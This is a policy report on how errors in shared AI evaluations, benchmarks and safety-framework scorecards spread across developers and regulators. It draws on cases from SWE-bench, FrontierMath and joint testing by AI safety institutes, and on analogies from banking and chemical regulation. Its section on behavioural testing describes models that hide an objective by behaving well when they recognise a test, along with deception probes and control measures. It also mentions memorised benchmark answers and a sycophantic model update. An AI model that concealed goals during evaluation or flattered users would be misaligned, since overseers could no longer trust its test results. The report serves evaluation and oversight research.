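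SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of one of 12 open-source projects and a description of a fault to fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in August 2024. Developers soon reported scores on it with most major releases.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In one flawed problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had chosen another name.

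The 59.4% figure applies only to these harder problems. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, although the 362 problems outside the harder group may also contain flaws.

A second flaw made models look better than they were. The projects are public, so developers' training data often includes the original fixes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Three competing companies built these models, but the models had probably learned from the same public pages. Anyone who took similar high scores from all three as independent confirmation would have been partly misled.

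OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation. Automated screening flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer inspection. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

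The replacement had similar flaws because its makers built it in a similar way. Both benchmarks take their tasks and tests from changes that programmers made to real projects. The programmers wrote each test to check one particular change, so it may reject a different solution that works equally well. This is a fairly clear case of a shared method carrying an error from one benchmark to the next, even though their tasks differ.

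FrontierMath's problems are original and mostly private, so its flaws had a different source. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems had serious errors, such as an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in the full review, released on 12 June 2026.

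By then, developers had been using the main set of 300 problems for more than 15 months and the 50 hardest for almost a year, judging by the completion dates on systems-analysis.ru, an online reference site.

### Would these errors have mattered for safety?

Models scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, but their ranking stayed much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts. Someone choosing the best model for mathematics would therefore have lost little by using the old version.

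A capability threshold is more vulnerable because it depends on the score itself. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that solved half of the original problems, and its new model could solve 60% of properly written problems. If the model had failed every flawed problem, it would have scored only about 35% (60% of the 58% that were properly written), and the developer would have left the safeguards off. The actual drop in score would have been smaller, since a model can still get some flawed problems right. But every developer using the same threshold would have made the same kind of mistake.

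The coding benchmarks had errors in both directions. Overly strict tests make a model look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous error when a high score triggers safeguards. Memorised answers and tests that accept incomplete fixes make it look stronger. These errors might partly cancel out in an average, but not reliably, and a developer who reduced only one of them could make the overall score less accurate.

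### Did wide use also help to find the flaws?

Common benchmarks also give outsiders something to check. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes by Anthropic and OpenAI models. The fixes came from runs that Epoch AI had already collected, and the review covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers found that many fixes that passed the automated tests were not good enough to accept. If each company had used its own private coding test, METR would have needed each company's permission to do this review.

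When a strong model fails the same problem in dozens of attempts, the problem itself may be flawed, so an auditor has good reason to check it as well as the model. OpenAI used this kind of evidence in both audits.

Still, outside scrutiny was slow and sometimes falsely reassuring. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, were confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of the top five systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They were also reassured by the earlier review, in which three people checked each problem. The 82 flawed problems OpenAI found imply a rate of at least 16%. The two audits may have defined a flaw differently, but the gap illustrates the risk of counting a new check as independent when it relies partly on an old one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*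 page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the 5% to 10% estimate.

AI reviewers should make such audits cheaper, as both organisations found, but different models often succeed on the same problems and may also overlook the same mistakes. By October 2025, at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's main set. Epoch had sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of those 165 problems were solved by at least two groups.

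Wide use would probably do less to expose errors in tests of dangerous abilities. Outside researchers can inspect a public coding problem, but a biosecurity group can't publish detailed questions about making a pathogen. Keeping those questions private also keeps them out of training data. FrontierMath's problems were kept private too, yet far more of them turned out to have errors than Epoch had estimated.

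### Gaps that every safety framework shares

Companies can also repeat one another's omissions. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 safety frameworks. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and grouped the criteria under four equally weighted subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. One or two researchers made the first assessments, and two others checked them for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

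OpenAI scored 33%, just behind Anthropic, and Cohere came last with 8%. The most relevant results are on the criteria where every company did badly. None scored above 10% for having a process to find unknown kinds of risk. No company published estimates of how likely and severe the harms in its risk scenarios were. The companies' plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do.

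Other weaknesses were common but not universal. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described anything close to a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. A company could improve on these points by copying a competitor. Across all the governance criteria, a framework that combined the best existing practices would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Copying would barely improve the search for unknown risks, because none of the 12 companies provides a good example.

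All 12 companies had made the same commitments in Seoul in 2024, which may explain some of the resemblance. But these problems are hard, and companies working alone might have left the same gaps. The scores can't separate the two explanations. They also predate some newer documents, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote for the new laws. Stelling and colleagues instead assessed an older version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

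The scorecard is also a shared method with blind spots. Its criteria come from an earlier proposal by a team that included Siméon Campos, who is also one of the scorers. The scorers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scorers disclose this, and publish their reasons for every score so that others can challenge them.

Other raters have disagreed. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but SaferAI gave Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gave it 5%. SaferAI looked only at written frameworks, while AI Lab Watch covered a wider range of safety practices. If a regulator had seen just one of these scorecards, its impression of Meta would have depended heavily on which one.

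### Can tests of behaviour support the safety claims?

The flaws discussed so far are in particular tests or documents. In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue more generally that behavioural tests cannot answer some of the questions regulators care about. They use the term for tests that judge a model by what it does, including benchmarks and red teaming.

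These tests are well suited to showing that a model has an ability, such as giving expert help with a nerve agent. Showing that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, is harder. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test can produce the same record as a model with no hidden objective.

The argument is easier to see with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

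odds after the test = odds before × P(good behaviour | hidden objective) / P(good behaviour | no hidden objective)

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the model would pass every test with or without one, the estimate stays at 1% however many tests it passes. New York and the EU could run entirely different behavioural tests and together learn no more about the hidden objective than either would alone. In the earlier probability model, this is a common cause that affects every check.

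Seth and Sankarapu examine 21 laws, policies and other governance documents. For each, they compare the access needed to verify its safety claims with the access that independent evaluators usually get. They call the difference the "audit gap". They judge that the gap is partly closable under the EU's AI Act, but that evaluators' current tools can't close it under California's SB 53.

As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model as well. A *linear probe*, for example, is a simple statistical test for a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one associated with deception. In one study they cite, probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Outside evaluators rarely have the access to run such tests. Seth and Sankarapu suggest starting with voluntary pilots and concede that internal evidence could turn out to be just as fragile.

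A regulator could reply that it doesn't need proof that a model has no hidden objective. Under the EU's Code, a developer justifies the remaining risk, and can do so partly by citing controls meant to work even if the model has bad intentions. A company might limit what the model can access, monitor its actions and require a person to approve dangerous ones. Seth and Sankarapu answer that such controls help only while they work, and give the regulator no evidence about the model itself. That is true, but regulators accept this kind of evidence elsewhere, such as when an inspector approves a chemical plant's containment without proof that no pipe will ever leak.

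Behavioural tests also provide some evidence if deceptive models sometimes give themselves away. Suppose a model with a hidden objective has a 20% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, and a harmless model always passes. Ten clean results would then lower a 1% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective to about 0.1%. But the tests may not be independent, because a model that has learned to recognise evaluations may pass all ten for the same reason.

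The position paper's reading of the laws is also less reliable than its point about hidden objectives. It checks only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text. SB 53 is one of the four, but the paper says it dropped the civil penalties in California's vetoed 2024 bill, without mentioning that SB 53 has its own. SB 53 also requires developers to assess dangerous capabilities and describe their approach, which is much less than proving that a model is safe.

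### How few people write the shared outputs?

The same organisations are behind several of the methods described so far. The STREAM reporting checklist, by McCaslin and colleagues, has eight authors, of whom two work for METR, two for SecureBio and two for GovAI, a research group on AI governance. Delaney and colleagues' guide to reporting internal use takes its model of means, motive and opportunity from METR and recommends STREAM for chemical and biological tests. METR also wrote a template safety framework and compared companies' policies, and it tests models before release.

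STREAM's history shows how an assumption could pass through several apparently separate steps. It began with a checklist by Luca Righetti of GovAI. The three lead authors independently extended that checklist, then merged the results. Working separately could have helped them catch individual slips, but because they all started from the same list, a subject missing from it might have been harder for any of them to notice. Righetti and two of his co-authors also later graded three companies' reports.

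The guide has a similar connection to industry. Because it draws on Anthropic's risk reports, it could carry over a weakness in the company's approach. Regulators who used the guide to judge Anthropic would be unlikely to notice that weakness.

None of this proves that an error has spread, and the shortage of experts makes some overlap hard to avoid. Overlap can also make the documents more consistent. McCaslin and colleagues consulted outside experts and had five people score two model reports using a late draft, to check whether their scores were similar. METR has published awkward findings about popular methods, including its own time-horizon measurements.

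As with the overlapping lists of risks, agreement between the guide, STREAM and a METR template is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had never worked together.

### Basel: did common rules lead banks to the same assets?

In banking, governments did adopt a common rule. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, agreed its first accord on bank capital in 1988. Capital is the money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs a bank's losses. The accord required capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets, with each asset weighted by its supposed risk. An ordinary business loan had a weight of 100%, and a home mortgage 50%.

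The weights gave banks a reason to prefer some assets to others. A bank with $100 of home mortgages needed $4 of capital (8% × 50% × $100). The 2004 version of the accord gave many top-rated mortgage securities a weight of 20%, and American regulators had adopted a similar rule in 2001. If the bank sold its mortgages and bought $100 of those securities, it needed only $1.60. The same capital could support two and a half times as many assets, although the new assets still depended on people repaying their mortgages.

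Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that internationally harmonised banking rules helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. She writes that these rules encouraged banks around the world to follow broadly similar strategies, which turned a mistake by regulators into a global problem. Because financial markets change so quickly, she doubts regulators can know the best rules in advance. She would therefore keep the Basel system but let countries depart from it, with other countries reviewing whether a departure made the whole system more dangerous.

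Without common minimums, a country with lax rules can help its banks undercut foreign competitors, which puts pressure on other countries to relax their own rules. If one of those banks fails, the losses can spread abroad. The 1988 accord's stated aims were to strengthen the international banking system and to reduce unequal competition. It set minimums, so countries could require more. Canada set higher capital requirements and a separate limit on borrowing, and none of its banks failed in the crisis.

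Canada's experience supports Romano's view that national differences are valuable, but it also shows that a common minimum need not remove them. The Basel capital rules also cannot explain the whole crisis. American lending standards had fallen, house prices had risen sharply, and credit rating agencies had badly underestimated the risk of mortgage securities. Banks around the world used the same ratings, so they would have shared an error even if their capital rules had been different.

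The incentive in this case could also arise in AI. Suppose regulators let any model that scored below 50% on a shared biology test go on sale with lighter safeguards. A developer whose model scored 52% could remove training material that resembled the test questions and bring the score down to 48%, without making the model much less useful to an attacker. Every other developer would have the same incentive. Developers currently get no such reward from the shared tests, because no authority has tied a legal benefit to them.

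The comparison with Basel is weaker on how damage spreads. Banks worsened one another's losses by selling similar assets at the same time, which pushed prices down further. Two AI models with the same undetected danger have no comparable way of making each other worse. But the argument for common minimums applies fairly well to AI, because a fixed minimum would limit how far developers that measure risk against their competitors could relax their standards.

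### Bisphenol A: when following the guideline counted for too much

The chemical industry's system for sharing test data has prevented much repeated work, but critics say its standards can favour the wrong evidence. The best-known dispute concerns bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical that is used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans and can imitate the hormone oestrogen. Many academic laboratories reported effects in animals at low doses, while large industry-funded studies found none at similar doses.

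In 2009 John Peterson Myers and more than 30 other scientists published *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data*. They objected that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had given special weight to two of the industry-funded studies, partly because these followed good laboratory practice. The agencies had given much less weight to many publicly funded studies.

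As Myers and colleagues pointed out, good planning and record-keeping don't ensure that an experiment can detect the effect it is looking for. One of the two studies used a strain of rat that they considered unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Such a rat would be unlikely to react to a weak imitation of it. They also argued that the standard studies relied on old measures, such as organ weight, and missed subtler changes that newer methods could find.

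The agencies and the industry scientists had reasonable answers. The guideline studies used many animals and a wide range of doses, and gave the chemical by mouth, which is how people mostly consume it. Some academic studies used only a few animals or a single dose, or injected the chemical. Others had results that different laboratories could not repeat. A regulator that accepted every positive finding from small studies would restrict many harmless chemicals.

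American government scientists later tried to settle the argument with a joint programme called CLARITY-BPA. The FDA ran a large guideline study, and academic teams used their own methods to examine animals and tissue from the same experiment. The FDA concluded in 2018 that the study supported the safety of the permitted uses of BPA, but some academic teams reported effects at the lowest dose. The two sides still disagreed about which measurements mattered, although they had shared an experiment.

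In 2023, however, EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake for BPA from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, a 20,000-fold reduction, largely because of effects on the immune system of mice. Germany's risk assessment institute and the European Medicines Agency disagreed with EFSA's method. The EU nevertheless banned BPA in most materials that touch food, with transition periods, while the FDA continued to permit many uses.

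This dispute shows that two authorities on different continents can rely on the same few studies because those studies meet a shared quality standard, even when meeting it is little evidence that the method is sensitive enough. The dispute doesn't prove that the guideline studies were wrong, because experts still disagree about the danger to people. It also doesn't show that the duty to accept foreign data caused the problem, since regulators under that system can still consider other studies, and EFSA eventually gave those more weight.

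AI regulators could repeat this with a checklist such as STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge safety, but a busy official might still prefer a fully documented multiple-choice test to a less well-documented red-teaming exercise in which an expert got dangerous help from the model.

A dispute about an AI test should be quicker to investigate than the dispute over BPA, where researchers had to raise new animals and wait for them to age. An evaluator who doubts a model's result can run a different test on the same version within days, if the developer has kept that version and allows access to it.

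## How can shared research be designed so that its errors are caught?

A second team can check an AI test result by testing the same model and comparing scores. Government institutes have done this in three joint exercises since 2024, through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members include the EU's AI Office. The exercises assessed testing methods rather than the safety of any model, and they show which mistakes a second team tends to find.

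### Three institutes, one model

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the open model Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the US institute got 96.4% and the UK 94.8%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The American and Singaporean scores differed even though both teams used the same eight worked examples in their prompts. The three teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to how the software picked out the final answer from the model's text and how long an answer could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

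The correction lowered the model's error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of its apparent mistakes came from the way Singapore had set up the test, even though the first score of 89.9% doesn't look suspicious on its own.

The teams also got different scores on a reading test, because they had deliberately written different prompts and not because anyone had made a mistake. The US institute let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt, and the model scored 82.7. It scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in the UK. Only the US result would have crossed a threshold of 80. For a dangerous ability, the highest score is usually the most informative, because an attacker can also improve a prompt. The institutes found it useful to report the whole range.

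For the cybersecurity part of the second exercise, in February 2025, members agreed on prompts and software beforehand. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that this saved time but gives no figure. But identical settings remove the disagreement between results that exposed Singapore's error. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original setup in the first exercise, they would presumably all have reported about 89.9%.

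The third exercise tried a compromise in which the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the same baseline hacking tests on two models, then each varied settings such as the prompt or the randomness of the model's output. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that no change of settings would have fixed. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the test environment couldn't reach a file on the internet, and both models failed every time. The teams found these errors by reading transcripts of the models' attempts.

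The institutes also checked their automated scoring. Two language models judged whether AI agents had behaved safely, and people judged the same records. One AI judge disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, so a second AI judge could not replace human reviewers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing AI judges by varying the model, the wording of its instructions and the language.

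Even the write-up of the third exercise contains an error: its list of key findings swaps the results for two models. In the analysis, more randomness hurt the model called E and hardly affected model F. Anyone who copied only the key findings into guidance would repeat the error.

### Sharing the report fields but not the test

Developers can share a list of what to report while choosing their own tests and pass marks, as they do with STREAM, the reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues. A flawed test then affects only the developers who chose it. But readers can't directly compare scores from different tests, and a developer can choose an easy test.

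Common fields also catch only the mistakes that a tester knows to write down. Under STREAM, testers report how software graded the answers and whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other software. Singapore's team could have described its grading honestly without knowing that anything was wrong. The guide to internal-use reports by Delaney and colleagues would give a second team more to check, because its technical annex includes the prompts, the scoring criteria and the software around the model. The first joint exercise suggests that the logs should be available too.

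The institutes have agreed on principles such as reproducibility and transparency. In February 2026 they were still discussing what information evaluators should share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

### A common core with an annex for each regime

A developer could put the facts about a test in a common core and its legal conclusions in a separate annex for each regime. The core would identify the model and the test, and list the scores and the active safeguards.

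Keeping each regime's conclusions in a separate annex would stop a conclusion written for California from ending up in a European report, where the question is different. If New York changed its law again, the developer would have to rewrite only one annex. But a mistake in the shared core would still affect the reports for every regime, so the core needs the most checking. The developer would also need a redacted version for publication.

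No developer appears to have published a report in exactly this form. Delaney and colleagues also propose separate annexes, but divide the material by how technical or sensitive it is, not by regime.

### A second test for high-stakes conclusions

The joint exercises mostly repeated or varied the same tests. This can expose faulty software, but it won't show whether the questions measure the wrong thing. Detecting that problem requires a second test with different authors, a different kind of task and a different scoring method.

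With the earlier assumptions of a 10% miss rate and β = 0.2, a second test would cut the chance of missing a dangerous ability to about 2.6%. A third would cut it only to about 2.1%, so the second test provides most of the benefit.

The second test also takes a lot of work. In the earlier invented example, a biological test took 200 working days and a common record saved 25, so another test of the same size would take eight times as long as the record saved. It makes sense to reserve this for conclusions such as "this model can't meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon", where a mistake could do great harm. Delaney and colleagues let developers cite a recent expensive study again while it remains valid. That spreads the cost, but it also keeps any error in the study in use for longer.

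The developer should decide beforehand what to do if the tests disagree. It could treat the more worrying result as correct until somebody explains the disagreement, though this would delay some harmless models.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, applies a similar idea to people. It calls on companies to bring in several outside evaluation organisations and encourage them to share where their conclusions differ.

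### Stating what could be wrong

Delaney and colleagues say a report should argue against its own conclusions, and they compare this rule with safety engineering in aviation and nuclear power. They also want developers to acknowledge uncertainty and, where possible, quantify it. As an example of a properly explained omission, they cite METR, which skipped certain sabotage tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 and stated that the model's limited ability to act autonomously made them unnecessary. If a later model is more capable, readers can see that this reason no longer applies.

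STREAM has a field for notable disagreements about the results, and it also covers whether the developer wrote down in advance what evidence would change its conclusion. Doing so makes it harder to explain away an awkward score. The institutes in the first joint exercise also suggested registering plans before testing.

The same rules would also work for a shared taxonomy or threshold. Its authors could list the risks they left out and the assumptions behind each number, so that a developer doesn't mistake a missing category for a safe one. The internal-use guide does some of this by stating that it excludes honest failures.

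Writing these passages takes time, and a company's lawyers may dislike publishing arguments against their own client. Whoever writes a report can also pick a weak counterargument that is easy to answer. An outside evaluator could write that passage instead. These rules are sensible, and evaluators already follow some of them, but nobody appears to have measured whether any of them leads readers to find more errors.

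### Versions and review dates

McCaslin and colleagues call their checklist "version 1" and plan to update it as practice improves. They invite researchers and regulators to help but have set no fixed date. With a review date, users would at least know when to check whether the advice is outdated. The plan could also include an earlier review if models started to beat the human experts a test uses for comparison.

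When a test is revised often, scores from different versions may not be comparable. Developers could report one model's scores on both the old and new versions, which would show how much the revision changed that model's score.

A filing also has to identify the exact model. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent 11,600 identical requests to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. Each reply included a code that, according to OpenAI, identifies the system behind it. Even the most stable model name, a dated version that users expect to stay fixed, returned 37 different codes.

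A change of hardware or serving software might be enough to produce a new code, so a new code doesn't prove that the model's behavior changed. An outsider can't tell which kind of change happened. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably more agreeable without changing its name, so anyone who had tested it days earlier couldn't know whether their results still held.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that developers run models on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the exact configuration. This would need equipment and key management that don't yet exist at commercial scale. Outsiders could instead probe the model regularly for changes in behaviour, which needs no cooperation from the developer but gives less certainty. For a regulatory filing, the developer could start more simply by recording the prompts and filters used with the model and a hash, which is a short code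 calculated from the model's files.

### A record of which filings rely on which test

Software engineers have a similar problem when they find a flaw in a component that many programs use. A public vulnerability record names the affected versions, and each program can keep a *lockfile*, a list of the exact version of every component in it. Engineers can compare the two to find which programs use an affected version.

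A developer could do the same for AI tests. Each entry in its *dependency record* would list the versions of the test, scoring software and model, the documents and decisions that use the result, and whether the conclusion depends on that result alone or has other support. The organisation that maintains the test would keep a separate list of users to warn, without needing to see their confidential filings.

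None of the four regimes appears to require such a record, and nobody seems to have tried one across AI filings. Somebody would have to update it whenever a document changed, and an incomplete record could be worse than none if staff trusted it. Software is an encouraging precedent, but a program loads its components automatically, while a sentence in a risk report can rely on a test without naming it.

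### Who should maintain a shared output?

Someone has to receive error reports, decide whether they are right and publish corrections. The main candidates are an independent research group, an industry body and a public authority.

| Maintainer | Speed | Access to unreleased models | Funding | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent group | Fast if it has the staff | Depends on developers' permission | Often short-term grants | Good if neither funders nor developers control its findings |
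| Industry body | Fast when members agree | Probably the best | Members | Weakest, since members judge corrections that affect their own models |
| Public authority | Usually slow | By agreement or legal power | Public budget or fees | Good from companies, less so from governments |

An independent group can publish a correction even if every developer dislikes it. But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that evaluators aren't fully independent if others control the computing and model access they need. All 12 African evaluation projects they studied had time-limited resources. Grants may pay for writing a good test, but someone still has to maintain it when the grant ends. In its letter, AI Evaluator Forum adds that companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings.

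Delaney and colleagues suggest that either regulators or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, produce standard report templates. The Forum's members know their own systems and could put a template into use quickly. But they would have more reason than regulators to delay a correction that pushed one of their models over a threshold. The same problem could affect the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create in September (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

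Public bodies already have some of the necessary access. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let the American and British institutes test models before release, as ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a consortium that is drafting testing standards and documentation templates, and has restarted its group on chemical and biological security.

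Public bodies tend to be slower, though. The international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, took 20 months to get from its first joint exercise to its first best-practice document, which UK AISI (2026) announced in July. Governments can also change a public body's priorities. In 2025 the American institute dropped "safety" from its name, and NIST (2026) says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A European regulator might reasonably want its own check on a test that such a body maintains.

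Involving regulators also has mixed effects. The EU's AI Office was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Its staff should therefore know how such tests go wrong, but an office may be slower to reject a method it helped develop.

Whoever maintains a test should let outsiders rerun it. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each joint exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's institute checked results in Kiswahili, one of the languages where AI judges were least reliable, but has no documented role in running the models. The records show that people well placed to notice the errors had little control over the tools, but not that this division of work caused the errors.

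A public authority is probably the best choice to maintain a test of biological weapons knowledge, because it can keep the questions secret and get access to unreleased models. An independent group could maintain a report template, which requires neither secrecy nor model access. A fee on all large developers could fund either body, much as one funds New York's new office, so that no company's payment depends on a particular result.

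### A hypothetical correction

In this invented example, a developer gives its new model 200 biology questions with the safety filters off. The scoring software counts 88 correct answers, or 44%, which is below the company's 50% threshold for stronger safeguards. Two months after release, another user of the software discovers that version 1.3 marks some correct answers wrong because of their formatting. The developer rescores its saved answers and finds 20 more correct ones, which raises the score to 108 out of 200, or 54%.

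The result appears in four filings, counting the system card that serves as the transparency report in both California and New York as one.

| Filing | How it uses the test | What must change | Found by searching for the test's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model report | Names the test, gives 44% and accepts the risk partly because the model is below the threshold | The score and the argument for accepting the risk | Yes |
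| System card for both states | Says the model is below the company's biology threshold, without naming the test | The conclusion | No |
| Internal-use summary for both states | Gives 44% for a "virology assessment", but relies on access controls that assume the model is dangerous | The score; the conclusion stands | No |
| Hiroshima submission | Names the test as one the company runs | Nothing | Yes |

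With a dependency record, the developer looks up version 1.3 and finds all four entries. It corrects three documents and leaves the Hiroshima submission unchanged. The record also lists the decision to release the model with lighter safeguards. That decision matters more than any of the documents because the model has in fact crossed the threshold. The test's maintainer warns every other company on its list of users.

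Without a record, the staff search their files for the test's name. They correct the European report, check the Hiroshima submission unnecessarily and miss the other two. The AI Office now knows that the model crossed the threshold, but the public system card still contains the claim that it didn't. California's and New York's regulators may not find out, since the AI Office has no general duty to tell them. If someone later notices the error, the company will find it harder to claim that it left the statement there in good faith.

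The correction is quick in both versions because the developer saved the model's answers. If it had kept only the final score, it would have to rerun the test on the same version of the model, which it might no longer have.
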